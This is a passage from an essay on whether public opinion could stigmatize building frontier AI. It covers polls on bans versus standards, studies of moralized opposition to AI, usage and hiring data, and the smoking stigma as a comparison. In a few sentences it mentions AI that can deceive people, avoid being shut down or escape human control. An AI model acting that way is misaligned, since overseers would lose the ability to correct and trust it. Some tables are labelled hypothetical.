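The emotions people report are mostly milder than disgust. When YouGov (2026) let 1,099 adult citizens pick any number of words from a list to describe how they felt about advances in AI, 54% chose "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 23% "scared". The list included neither disgust nor anger. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) asked about anger, and the share who felt it rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Anger is closer to the outrage that follows a broken taboo, but people may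 be angry about lost jobs rather than about anyone building superintelligence.

### Standards, a ban or no rules

The most informative poll on prohibition is AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), because it changed what people could choose instead of a ban. The institute, which studies advanced AI and polls the public about it, questioned 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026. It described three policies:

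- **Standards:** companies must take safety and security measures for their most advanced models, with guardrails to keep AI from helping to make biological weapons or escaping human control.
- **A temporary ban:** nobody may build systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe.
- **No regulation:** users bear all the responsibility for illegal activity.

Voters then chose between two policies at a time.

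| Choice | First policy | Second policy | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Standards or a temporary ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

Support for the ban was 63% when the alternative was no regulation, but 21% when the alternative was standards. A hypothetical electorate shows how the same people could produce all three results.

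| First choice | Second choice | Share of voters |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Standards | 21% |
| Standards | Ban | 42% |
| Standards | No regulation | 9% |
| Standards | Can't choose between the other two | 6% |
| No regulation | Standards | 8% |
| Unsure about everything | | 14% |

These voters would match every figure in the real poll to within one percentage point. A pollster who asked them to choose between a ban and no regulation could announce that 63% wanted a ban. A pollster who offered all three policies would find 57% for standards, 21% for a ban and 8% for no regulation. The two results for a ban differ because 42% of the voters prefer standards but would choose a ban over no regulation.

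Someone who thought it taboo to build more powerful AI would choose the ban over either alternative, because standards would still allow it to be built. At most 21% of voters can have done so. Even some of them might eventually accept more powerful AI, since the ban would end once research proved the systems safe. These results look much more like a demand for regulation than a taboo.

However, support for some taboos could be higher than 21%. The ban covered all systems more powerful than today's, so a voter who objects only to superintelligence could reasonably have chosen standards instead. The poll also made standards sound effective by describing guardrails against the worst risks. A voter who doubted that any guardrail could contain a superintelligent system might have preferred the ban if the question had mentioned that doubt.

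Demands for regulation can also be strong. In the same poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. If no company could ever demonstrate this, enforcing the condition would have the same effect as a ban, even if nobody felt disgust at the technology.

The institute found a smaller shift on data centers, and banning them kept more support than banning powerful AI. When the alternative was a local data center with no AI rules, 57% wanted a ban, compared with 38% when the alternative came with guardrails. People may object to a data center's noise and demand for electricity, as they would to a factory's, without considering frontier AI wrong.

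The institute's results call for some caution because its sample came from online panels that people join by choice, although it reports that YouGov got similar results when it repeated some of the institute's questions in 2023. The institute found that worry about AI rises with age, from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those 65 and older. Other polls found more negative views among younger people. In the NBC News poll, negative views outnumbered positive ones by more than 40 points among voters aged 18 to 34, while men over 50 were slightly favorable. Gallup found that 47% of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, compared with 39% of all adults. This disagreement matters for stigma because AI companies hire many of their engineers young.

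### Two-thirds for prohibition

Another poll seems to contradict the AI Policy Institute's. In September 2026 Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules, and would permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that 68% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. Support was 72% among Democrats and 63% among Republicans.

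The two polls' results are more consistent than they appear. Voters who are asked only whether they support a bill compare it with the present situation, and Congress had passed no major law on AI safety. The closest comparison in the institute's poll is the choice between a temporary ban and no regulation, where respondents preferred the ban by 63% to 17%. If Data for Progress had offered mandatory standards as an alternative, support for prohibition would probably have been much lower.

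The bill also combined a pause with a permanent ban, so a voter who wanted only the pause had to accept or reject both. The superintelligence it would ban was AI that could surpass human thinking and resist attempts to shut it down, which is harder to defend than AI that is just very capable. The warnings from inside the industry can't explain much of the support, because Data for Progress released its results the day after Coxon resigned.

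A year earlier the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, published a survey of 2,000 adults by the firm Bryson Gillette. Its *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) emphasizes that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. The full report, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), shows that this total combines the 30% who chose "never" with the 34% who would allow development after proof of safety. For AI as good as human experts, only 17% chose "never".

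In late September 2026 the same firm asked 1,000 registered voters a simpler question. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it.

| Poll | What people were answering | Strictest answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Standards or a temporary ban | 21% for the ban |
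| Bryson Gillette, fall 2025 | Whether and when to develop superhuman AI | 30% never |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Four views on pace | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated |
| Bryson Gillette, September 2026 | Whether companies should build superintelligent AI | 58% opposed |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% for the ban |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Support or oppose the bill | 68% in support |

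The strictest answer got 30% or less when people could choose a milder form of caution, and 58% or more when they couldn't.

### Sponsors and wording

The groups that pay for polls also choose the questions. The Future of Life Institute found that a majority would delay or prohibit superhuman AI, and Data for Progress found that a majority supported a bill by two progressives. Both majorities can be real, because many voters will accept several policies when the alternative is doing nothing.

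Some questions are harder to defend because their wording encourages one answer. The advocacy group Demand Progress asked 2,000 adults whether AI could be used in dangerous ways in the next few years, "for instance by developing biological, chemical, radioactive and/or nuclear weapons or blackmailing users" (*AI Safety Toplines*, 2025). Sixty-three percent said yes, which is surprisingly low given that the question supplied frightening examples and asked only whether such things could happen. A Fox News poll with no advocacy sponsor had a similar problem, since few people will argue against being careful. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach that managed risks, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.

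Sponsorship doesn't explain the general demand for rules. Quinnipiac has no evident stake in AI policy, and 86% of its respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies "even if it slows down AI development". YouGov found that 75% wanted more regulation of AI and 4% wanted less. When Rutgers asked people to choose between strict regulation and minimal regulation to promote innovation, 59% chose strict and 25% chose minimal. The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight different ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%.

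People also support conflicting policies. The 2025 survey by Bryson Gillette asked separately about several approaches to advanced AI. Among respondents who worked in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavily regulated development, so at least a few must have supported both. Their answers to either question alone would be a poor guide to what they would do.

### What people know about superintelligence

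Few people had a settled view of superintelligence before a pollster described it to them. Bryson Gillette told respondents that superhuman AI would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", and gave examples such as designing better AI systems and outmaneuvering human organizations. It also told them that supporters expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks. The answers were partly reactions to this description. The firm's 2026 poll used a shorter one, AI smarter than humans at nearly everything.

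In a Bryson Gillette poll, people who scored higher on 16 questions about what AI can already do were more opposed to superhuman AI. If opposition came only from ignorance, they should have been less opposed. Among the 24% of people with high scores, 72% wanted to prohibit superhuman AI or delay it until it is proven safe, compared with 49% of the 15% with low scores. But the quiz gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so people who follow news about AI's dangers would score well. That news might have made them more opposed, or they might follow it because they were already worried.

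The result was different when respondents rated their own knowledge. Of those who called it advanced or expert, 46% supported unrestricted development, an unusually high share. Some of them were probably overconfident, and others worked in the industry. Researchers would need an experiment that taught people about superintelligence to find out whether learning more increases or reduces their opposition.

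People may also tell a pollster they care about AI without voting on it. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue, but someone can predict that about politics in general and still base their own vote on food prices. The AP-NORC poll suggests that AI would be a hard issue to vote on, since 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither party.

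### Competition with China

A taboo on building frontier AI would have to overcome the wish to build it before a rival does. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a June survey of 3,488 adults, 43% thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, and another 34% thought it somewhat important. In February, 63% had told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, so probably at least 40% of Americans think this and also consider it at least somewhat important for the country to lead.

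People can consistently want everyone to slow down and still want to be ahead, just as many support both nuclear disarmament and nuclear deterrence. But the argument from competition could weaken their support for stopping at home. Republicans are more open to that argument, with 54% calling American leadership extremely or very important, compared with 34% of Democrats. However, Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half felt that way about competing with China.

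Opinion in China appears far more favorable to AI. In a 2024 Ipsos poll of 32 countries, 83% of respondents in China agreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. The Chinese respondents were more urban and educated than the country as a whole, and some may have hesitated to criticize a technology their government promotes. The question was also about ordinary products, which people can like while opposing superintelligence. Still, the poll gives no reason to expect a taboo that formed in America to spread to China by itself.

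### How much opposition a taboo would need

Nobody knows what share of the public has to oppose a technology before a taboo can hold. Opposition to human cloning would be hard to match, since 86% of Americans call it wrong and the same share once told Gallup that producing cloned babies should be illegal. The taboo on chemical weapons suggests that somewhat less opposition may be enough, since about three-quarters of Americans sincerely oppose using them and nearly all governments condemn them.

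The share who would never allow superhuman AI, 30%, is far below either figure. That comparison is a little unfair because Gallup asks only whether cloning is acceptable or wrong. If it offered a third answer, such as allowing licensed cloning for infertile couples, some of the 86% might choose it. The Data for Progress poll is more comparable because people could only support or oppose the bill. Its 68% figure is 18 points below the share who wanted to outlaw reproductive cloning.

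Who belongs to the majority matters more than its size. Even if everyone who said "never" refused to work on frontier AI, companies could recruit from the rest, and people who already work in AI are more favorable to it than the public is. A smaller group could have more effect if it included the judges, investors or legislators whose permission or money a company needs.

It is also unclear how many of the 30% hold anything like a taboo. Only 14% of respondents in the 2025 survey thought that solving major scientific challenges, the main promised benefit of superhuman AI, was a bad reason to develop it. More than half of those who would never allow it therefore did not call this a bad reason. Their answers don't show whether they weighed the benefit and found the danger greater, or think that no benefit could justify building it.

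## Studies of whether opposition to AI is moral

Psychologists say a person holds a moral conviction when they believe that something is fundamentally wrong, and wrong for everyone. Someone who merely dislikes AI may not mind what other people do with it. Moral convictions feel like facts to the people who hold them, carry strong emotion and resist cost-benefit analysis, according to the review *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*. Research summarized in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) also links them to intolerance of opposing views, resistance to majority opinion and political activity. A conviction becomes a taboo only when most of a community shares it and penalizes people who defy it. Surveys of individual attitudes can show how many people hold a conviction, but not whether it has become a taboo.

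### A test for moral conviction

To test whether opposition to a technology is moral, researchers usually ask its opponents whether they would still object if it proved safe and beneficial. They call people who say yes "consequence-insensitive" and treat that answer as a sign that a sacred value is involved.

The AI studies borrow this test from research on genetically modified (GM) food. Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016), in *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, asked Americans whether they opposed genetically engineering plants and animals, and whether they agreed with three further statements:

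- It should be "prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks" (consequence insensitivity).
- Allowing some of it is as wrong as allowing twice as much (quantity insensitivity).
- It would be wrong even in a country where nobody thought so (universalism).

Of the 803 people who answered consistently, 64% opposed the practice, and 71% of those opponents wanted it prohibited whatever the risks and benefits. These "absolutists" also felt more disgust than other opponents when they imagined someone eating GM food (5.48 against 4.42 on a scale of 1 to 9). Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2025), in *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, later found that even higher shares of opponents held their view regardless of the consequences, with 81% in the United States, 87% in Germany and 93% in France.

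Other psychologists doubt that so many people ignore consequences. *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food “Morally Absolutist”?* reports five studies in which most supposed absolutists misunderstood the question or couldn't give a valid answer. When the researchers clarified the question and screened out people who couldn't answer it, hardly any absolutists remained. Most opponents would welcome GM food once the researchers had helped them imagine a world where it was safe and useful. Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, reanalyzed the original data and concluded that perceived harm predicted the absolutists' judgments 30 times better than disgust did. Scott and her coauthors rejected both the conclusion and the number. Hicks (2016), in *No, psychologists haven’t shown that GMO opponents don’t care about evidence*, objected to how journalists and others had interpreted the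 original study.

The critics are probably right that the question exaggerates people's insensitivity to consequences. Someone who thinks GM food is dangerous may hear "however minor the risks" as "however minor the company says the risks are". But in the study by Inbar and his coauthors, consequence-insensitive opponents were less willing to eat the food and more willing to campaign against it. The measure is therefore better evidence of how strongly people object than of whether facts could change their minds.

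Strong objections also don't necessarily stop a technology from being used. GM food had already been in general use for about twenty years when nearly half of Americans told Scott and her coauthors that genetic engineering should be prohibited regardless of the benefits.

### The moralization of AI

Oldemburgo de Mello, Inzlicht and colleagues, in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, tested in four studies whether some resistance to AI is moral. They began with 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and measured how much moral language appeared in those about AI. It was slightly more common than in headlines about GM organisms and vaccines. It increased after the launches of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E, most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's release in late 2022. This is evidence about journalism more than about the public, and the moral language may not be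 aimed at AI, as when a headline describes students cheating with chatbots.

The next studies questioned representative samples of Americans about several applications of AI. Between 6% and 44% opposed each application. Most opponents said they would oppose it whatever its risks and benefits. Most also said that it would be equally wrong on a smaller or larger scale, and that it would be wrong even in a country where people accepted it. An early version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* covered only four applications. Most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for AI-generated art, AI companions and legal AI, but not for chatbots.

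The table compares these results with those for GM food and for fishing that kills dolphins, another practice Scott and her coauthors included.

| Practice | Opposed | Consequence-insensitive share of opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Fishing that kills dolphins | 93% | 77% |
| Genetically engineering plants and animals | 64% | 71% |
| Applications of AI | 6–44% | Most |

If more than half the opponents of the least popular AI application would oppose it regardless of its consequences, they made up between 22% and 44% of the sample. For the most popular application, the range is 3% to 6%. So fewer ordinary people seem to have a moral objection to AI than to GM food, although headlines moralized AI at least as much.

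Oldemburgo de Mello and her coauthors then tested whether people judge each application separately. They used structural equation modeling, a statistical method that can show whether one unobserved trait accounts for the correlations among many answers. A model with a single trait fit best. People who objected more than average to one application tended to object more to the others, even though the applications had little in common. The researchers interpret this trait as a general moral sentiment about AI, but distrust of AI companies, or a belief that AI makes too many mistakes, might produce the same pattern. Either way, the result gives some support to Geoffrey Miller's expectation that disgust at particular products would spread to the whole field.

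People who moralized AI usually gave practical reasons for opposing it. The researchers think these people feel that AI is wrong and then look for arguments. The critics of the GM research could argue instead that these people's objections are practical and that they misunderstood the question about consequences. An interviewer could test this by resolving each practical worry in turn and checking whether the opposition remained.

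The last study measured behavior by inviting earlier participants back, some after 75 days and others after 573, to do a grading task in which using AI would benefit them. People who scored one standard deviation higher on moralization used AI 42% less. For example, if people with average scores used it on 50 items out of 100, people one standard deviation higher would use it on about 29. The long delay makes it unlikely that people were just trying to match their recent answers. But people who doubted that AI could grade well might have both scored high on moralization and avoided using it, so the result doesn't prove that moral conviction caused the lower use.

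### How many people call AI immoral

Verasight's *Most Americans land in the middle on whether AI is moral* reports a poll from early 2025 in which 1,000 adults rated AI from 1 (extremely immoral) to 7 (extremely moral).

| Rating | Share |
|---|---|
| 1 (extremely immoral) | 8% |
| 2 | 9% |
| 3 | 19% |
| 4 | 39% |
| 5 | 15% |
| 6 | 6% |
| 7 (extremely moral) | 5% |

36% considered AI more immoral than moral, 25% considered it more moral than immoral, and 39% chose the midpoint. About half of the people on the immoral side chose the mildest rating. People who chose the midpoint may think AI is morally mixed, think morality doesn't apply to it, or have never thought about it. The question also doesn't specify an action, so a person who rates "AI" as a 2 may be thinking of a student's essay, a deepfake or a company's treatment of its workers.

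### Whether experience weakens disapproval

Judgments vary much more when people rate specific uses. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) had a representative sample of 589 Americans each rate 12 of 100 applications on a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons averaged 1.31, and thanking an AI assistant averaged 6.01. This is compatible with the single factor that Oldemburgo de Mello and her coauthors found, because some people can be more hostile than others to all uses of AI while nearly everyone agrees about which uses are worst.

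Participants also ticked whether each application was risky, beneficial, dishonest or unnatural, and whether it reduced accountability. These five qualities predicted 91% of the variation in average acceptability among the applications. A stricter check, designed to remove the influence of people's existing attitudes on what they ticked, reduced this to 47%. For uses of AI by organizations, the estimated relationship was

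acceptability = 5.92 − 1.64 × risk + 1.05 × benefit − 2.27 × dishonesty − 2.62 × unnaturalness − 0.99 × reduced accountability

where each quality is the share of people who ticked it, from 0 to 1. If 30 percentage points more people call one use unnatural than another, and the two are otherwise alike, the formula puts its acceptability 0.79 points lower. The same difference in perceived benefit is worth only 0.32 points, and that estimate could be chance. For personal uses, benefit mattered more than anything else. People may therefore be quicker to excuse an AI tool that helps them than a company's use of AI that helps someone.

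People with more experience of AI found its applications more acceptable, so a stigma seems less likely to grow as use spreads. The correlation was only 0.22, however, which means experience accounted for about 5% of the differences in acceptance between people. When Eriksson and colleagues compared experience of a particular application with acceptance of it, the typical correlation was higher for personal uses (0.34) but about the same for organizational ones (0.21). The most familiar applications were also the most accepted.

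The study measured people only once, so it can't show whether using AI makes people more tolerant of it or tolerant people use it more. The results for organizations' use of AI slightly favor the first explanation, because people often don't choose whether their employer or bank uses AI. People with more AI experience also saw more benefit and less risk, dishonesty and unnaturalness in it, and these views accounted for about 44% of the link between experience and acceptance.

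Even if familiarity makes people more tolerant, it may make them tolerant only of what they use. Many motorists buy gasoline every week and still dislike oil companies. Likewise, someone who relies on a chatbot to write letters could think building a superintelligence is monstrous. But if most people use AI, a stigma on everything connected with it would apply to them too, and they would have a reason to resist that stigma.

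AI users already face some stigma. In four studies with 1,219 participants in three countries, *A Costly Co-Pilot?* found that people judged someone who used AI for a task to have lower moral character than someone who did the task unaided, because using AI appeared to take less effort. This objection to laziness gives nobody a reason to shun the engineers who built the tool.

### Is it reasonable to moralize AI?

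Michael Inzlicht, a University of Toronto psychologist who co-wrote the moralization study, regards moralization as a failure to think clearly. In the announcement of his talk for Heterodox Academy's *Can We Think Clearly About AI?* (2026), he argued that it leads people to ignore evidence, forgo benefits and "treat an empirical question as a settled verdict." In *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most*, Oldemburgo de Mello (2026) thought keeping the fiercest critics in the discussion would be harder than getting companies to build responsibly. Her experiments didn't compare the difficulty of these tasks, and companies have more money and lobbyists than their critics do.

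*When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* suggests an evolutionary reason for doubting moral reactions to AI. Overlooking a cheat used to do people more harm than suspecting someone honest, so they became quick to see wrongdoing in anything emotionally charged, and they often invent their reasons afterward. This may explain why people moralize too readily, but it doesn't show that any particular objection to AI is mistaken.

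Some critics of AI deny that they are avoiding the conversation. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna answered a similar complaint from the business professor Ethan Mollick in their newsletter, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. They had written a book, *The AI Con*, to reject the way AI's promoters frame the subject, which is different from refusing to discuss it. The Handbasket's *Hating AI is good, actually* goes further and defends shunning AI as "the human choice".

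Inzlicht's criticism also confuses indifference to benefits with indifference to evidence. An illustrator who objects that a company trained its model on her drawings without permission may not care how useful the model is, but she would probably withdraw the objection if she learned that the company had licensed the drawings. Similarly, people who opposed slavery wouldn't have changed their minds if it had proved more profitable, and few people now think they should have. The criticism applies better to people who say they oppose AI because it uses too much water, then find another reason when they learn that it uses less than they thought.

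Oldemburgo de Mello seems to accept part of this. In a later essay, *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), she agreed that it could be reasonable to consider AI wrong whatever its consequences, then asked whether doing so is reasonable given what people know about AI.

### Building is not the same as using

The main gap in this research is that it covers the use of AI rather than its development. A person can object to AI companions and have no opinion about who trains the next frontier model. The closest evidence on people who build AI comes from *Embedding ethics up front in AI and robotics*, a survey of future engineers. About 40% had a moral objection to some technology or advance in robotics or AI, 31% had none, and the rest didn't know or had no opinion. The objections mostly concerned machines that make grave decisions without human oversight in war, criminal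 justice or medicine, so an engineer who held them could still be happy to work on a frontier model.

Consequence insensitivity may also be the wrong test for frontier AI. The main argument against superintelligence is that it could kill everyone, so people who accept that argument should change their minds if someone proves superintelligence safe, and the test would count them as having no moral conviction. Yet people condemn drunk drivers severely, even though few would object to drunk driving if it were harmless. A stigma on reckless AI companies could work the same way, though companies could escape it more easily because they would only have to persuade people that they were being careful.

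A better survey would ask directly about AI builders and vary the consequences it describes. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of autonomous weapons, measured principled opposition in nine countries using three statements, including one that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. It acknowledges that testing opposition based on outcomes would require questions that vary performance, legality and civilian harm.

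For frontier AI, each participant could read about a company that plans to build a superintelligent system. Researchers would randomly vary whether the system's danger is unknown or independent experts have shown it to be safe, and whether its benefits are modest or include cures for several major diseases. The invented results below show the share of participants who would forbid the project.

| | Modest benefits | Cures for major diseases |
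|---|---|---|
| Danger unknown | 70% | 62% |
| Shown to be safe | 34% | 22% |

In this example, most of the opposition depends on danger, but 22% of people object even to a safe system that cures diseases. Other participants would read similar stories about human cloning. If 60% still wanted to forbid safe cloning that helped infertile couples, the taboo on cloning would be nearly three times as widespread as the one on AI. Researchers would also have to ask whether participants believed the technology was safe, since otherwise the 22% might include people who didn't trust the experts.

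The survey should then ask how people would act on their views, such as whether they would work for an AI developer, invest in one or stay friends with someone who did. Some respondents should face a real choice, such as between a $3 bonus from an AI developer and a $2 bonus from a university. The survey would also need separate samples of machine-learning engineers, investors and employees of chip suppliers, whose refusal to cooperate would hurt a developer most.

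## What people do: use of AI, work at AI companies and investment in them

Giving up a useful product, turning down a salary or selling a profitable share is stronger evidence of disapproval than telling a pollster that AI is harmful, because it requires a sacrifice. So far few people seem to be making one. AI has more than a billion users, companies compete fiercely for researchers, and investors keep putting in money. Use is the weakest evidence about a taboo on building AI, because people who use current systems may still object to building new ones.

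### More users and more worry

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the company's weekly audience at 1.2 billion people. In December, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) gave about the same number for ChatGPT alone, up from more than 900 million in February. Over 100 million of those users pay, or roughly one in twelve. Google's chatbot, Gemini, passed a billion monthly users in August (Google, *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month*, 2026), after gaining 350 million in a year (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026).

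Adding these figures together would overstate AI use, since many people use both products and a monthly count includes people who opened the app once. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) points out that OpenAI may also count a person with several accounts or devices more than once. But even if one in six of ChatGPT's weekly users is a duplicate, a billion remain. OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion earlier in the year. CTV News mentions increased competition from rivals, but people who switch from ChatGPT to Gemini are still using AI.

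In March 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll questioned 1,397 American adults and repeated several questions from April 2025. Use rose while opinion got worse.

| | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Have used AI to research a topic | 37% | 51% |
| Have used AI to analyze data | 17% | 27% |
| Have used AI to create images | 16% | 24% |
| Have never used AI tools | 33% | 27% |
| Expect more harm than good in their daily lives | 44% | 55% |
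| Expect AI to reduce the number of jobs | 56% | 70% |

At least 28% of adults must have used AI and also expected it to do more harm than good, since 55% expected this and only 27% had never used AI. The same calculation for 2025 gives a minimum of 11%.

The heaviest users of AI are not the least worried about it. In the Fox News poll from December 2025, voters under 30 were three times as likely as those 65 and older to use AI every month. Balara reports that worry had risen by 13 points in two years among the under-30s, compared with 7 points among all voters. In the Quinnipiac poll, half of the people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. Eriksson and colleagues found that people with more experience of AI accept its applications more readily, but these polls give little reason to expect that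 wider use will make the public more accepting of AI.

Use is also a poor measure of approval, because people may feel they can't stop while others continue. A student who avoids AI competes with classmates who don't. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found such a trap in social media, in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023). American college students wanted $59 on average to give up TikTok for a few weeks while everyone else kept it, but would have paid $28 for everyone at their college, themselves included, to lose it. AI may be different, since a person who uses it to understand a medical bill benefits whatever other people do. A similar experiment on students or office workers could test whether AI use is also a trap.

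### How a popular product could block a stigma, or spread one

People are reluctant to penalize something they do themselves. A user who calls AI developers monstrous has to justify using their products, or accept criticism from friends for it. Softening the objection is easier than giving up the product. Habit adds to the reluctance, because someone who opens a chatbot twenty times a day no longer decides each time whether to use it. The benefits also tend to be personal and immediate. One in five Americans told Quinnipiac they had used AI for medical advice, and 15% had used it for personal advice. Few of them can point to an equally concrete harm they have suffered from the development of frontier models.

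But people can depend on a service and still despise those who provide it. Early modern German towns needed executioners, yet respectable townspeople refused to eat with them or let their children marry into executioners' families. Guilds barred executioners' sons from other trades, and many therefore took up their fathers' work, so the towns still had executioners. A stigma on AI developers could likewise coexist with heavy use of AI without stopping the developers' work.

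Popularity could also help a stigma spread. Hardly anyone outside the chemical industry had heard of Mobay when it refused to supply the US Army with an ingredient for nerve gas. ChatGPT is a household name, so a parent whose child has come to harm after talking to it knows whom to blame. Users run into AI's faults every week, so they are ready to listen when a scandal breaks. They can also act on a grievance by cancelling their subscriptions, which they can't do with a missile maker.

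A boycott usually targets a brand, so it could change one company's behavior without making frontier AI much harder to build. If 5% of ChatGPT's 100 million paying subscribers cancelled plans costing $20 a month, OpenAI would lose $1.2 billion a year. But if four in five of them moved to another company's chatbot, the industry as a whole would lose only $240 million a year, and rivals might spend the money they gained on frontier models. Individual consumers are also only part of the market, and an employee who disapproves of ChatGPT can't cancel her employer's contract. Earlier in 2026 OpenAI was getting more than 40% of its revenue from business customers and expected that share to reach half by the end of the year.

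### How smoking became disreputable

Cigarettes are a good test of whether a product can be too popular to stigmatize. In 1965 about half of American men smoked, and hosts put out ashtrays for their guests. Researchers in Britain and the United States had linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950, and the US Surgeon General confirmed the link in January 1964. The table shows the share of American adults who smoked, according to the government's National Health Interview Survey, and some of the measures that followed.

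| Year | Adults who smoked | Measures in the years that followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 42.4% | Warnings on packs (1966), no advertising on television or radio (1971) |
| 1974 | 37.1% | Minnesota requires nonsmoking areas in public places (1975) |
| 1985 | 30.1% | Surgeon General's report on secondhand smoke (1986), no smoking on most domestic flights (1990) |
| 1995 | 24.7% | Tobacco companies settle with 46 states (1998), New York City bans smoking in bars (2003) |
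| 2005 | 20.9% | Federal tax rises from $0.39 to $1.01 a pack (2009) |
| 2015 | 15.1% | Minimum age for buying tobacco rises to 21 (2019) |
| 2022 | 11.6% | |

The smoking rate took about 40 years to halve. The first measures focused on the harm smokers did to themselves, which made smoking look foolish more than shameful. Evidence on secondhand smoke changed that. In 1981 the epidemiologist Takeshi Hirayama reported that Japanese women who didn't smoke were more likely to die of lung cancer if their husbands did, and the Surgeon General's 1986 report concluded that secondhand smoke causes disease in healthy nonsmokers. Office workers now had grounds to complain about a colleague's smoking, because it harmed them too. Indoor bans then moved smokers onto the sidewalk, where passersby could see them.

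Lawsuits damaged the tobacco companies' reputation. In 1994 the heads of seven companies testified to Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive, but internal documents that came out over the next few years showed that company researchers had known it was. Campaigns aimed at teenagers used this material to portray the industry as dishonest.

It is hard to tell how much of the decline in smoking came from stigma, because taxes also made cigarettes expensive, people feared cancer, and nicotine gum and later vapes gave smokers a substitute. Benjamin Alamar and Stanton Glantz tried to isolate the effect of stigma in *Effect of Increased Social Unacceptability of Cigarette Smoking on Reduction in Cigarette Consumption* (2006). They estimated that Americans would have bought about 15% fewer cigarettes if the rest of the country had found smoking as unacceptable as Californians did.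 The decline in smoking probably also added to the stigma, since people find it easier to condemn smoking where few of their friends smoke.

Tobacco shows that a stigma can overcome habit and addiction, even when tens of millions of people are implicated as users, but it is much less encouraging for anyone who hopes to stop production. Smoking fell by nearly three-quarters between 1965 and 2022, yet the companies are still profitable, and in 2018 only a quarter of Americans told Gallup that smoking should be illegal. The stigma also took a long time to reach the industry's researchers. *The BMJ*, a leading medical journal, stopped considering studies funded by tobacco companies in 2013, almost half a century after the Surgeon General's first report. AI companies still help fund their field's main conferences and present papers there.

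AI would be harder to stigmatize than cigarettes in several ways. Most smokers say they want to quit. A colleague's smoke is also immediately unpleasant, whereas people can't directly perceive a training run. Deepfakes and lost jobs are closer to secondhand smoke because they harm people who never chose to use AI, but most of these harms come from models that already exist. Doctors, who knew the most about the danger of smoking, were among the first to quit, whereas people who work in AI view it more favorably than the public does.

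The biggest difference from smoking may be how much time there is. Joe Benton, a researcher who left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026, thinks AI agents smarter than anyone alive may exist within a couple of years. If he is right, a stigma that developed as slowly as the one on smoking would come decades too late.

### Prestige, pay and refused offers

Jobs at AI companies are better evidence than subscriptions about a taboo on building AI, because the people who take them do the building. These jobs show strong signs of prestige. The *New York Times* reported in 2025 that Meta had agreed to pay Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years. Time magazine named the "Architects of AI" its Person of the Year for 2025, which is more ambiguous evidence than pay. Time chooses people for their influence, good or bad, and chose Adolf Hitler for 1938, so the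 title doesn't prove that its editors admired them.

Scarcity explains these pay packages well enough. Few people know how to train a frontier model, and a company that plans to spend tens of billions of dollars on chips can justify a very high salary for someone who makes them work 1% better. Stigma could also raise pay, since companies that people find shameful have to offer more. To find such a premium, researchers would have to compare pay at frontier developers with pay at equally rich companies that want the same skills for something nobody objects to, such as weather forecasting.

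Refused offers are just as easy to misread. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, Andrew Tulloch, a cofounder of the startup Thinking Machines Lab, declined an offer from Meta in 2025 that could have been worth $1.5 billion. Meta disputed that description. Tulloch was already building AI at his own company, and he joined Meta that October, so his refusal was not evidence of a sacred value that no money could buy.

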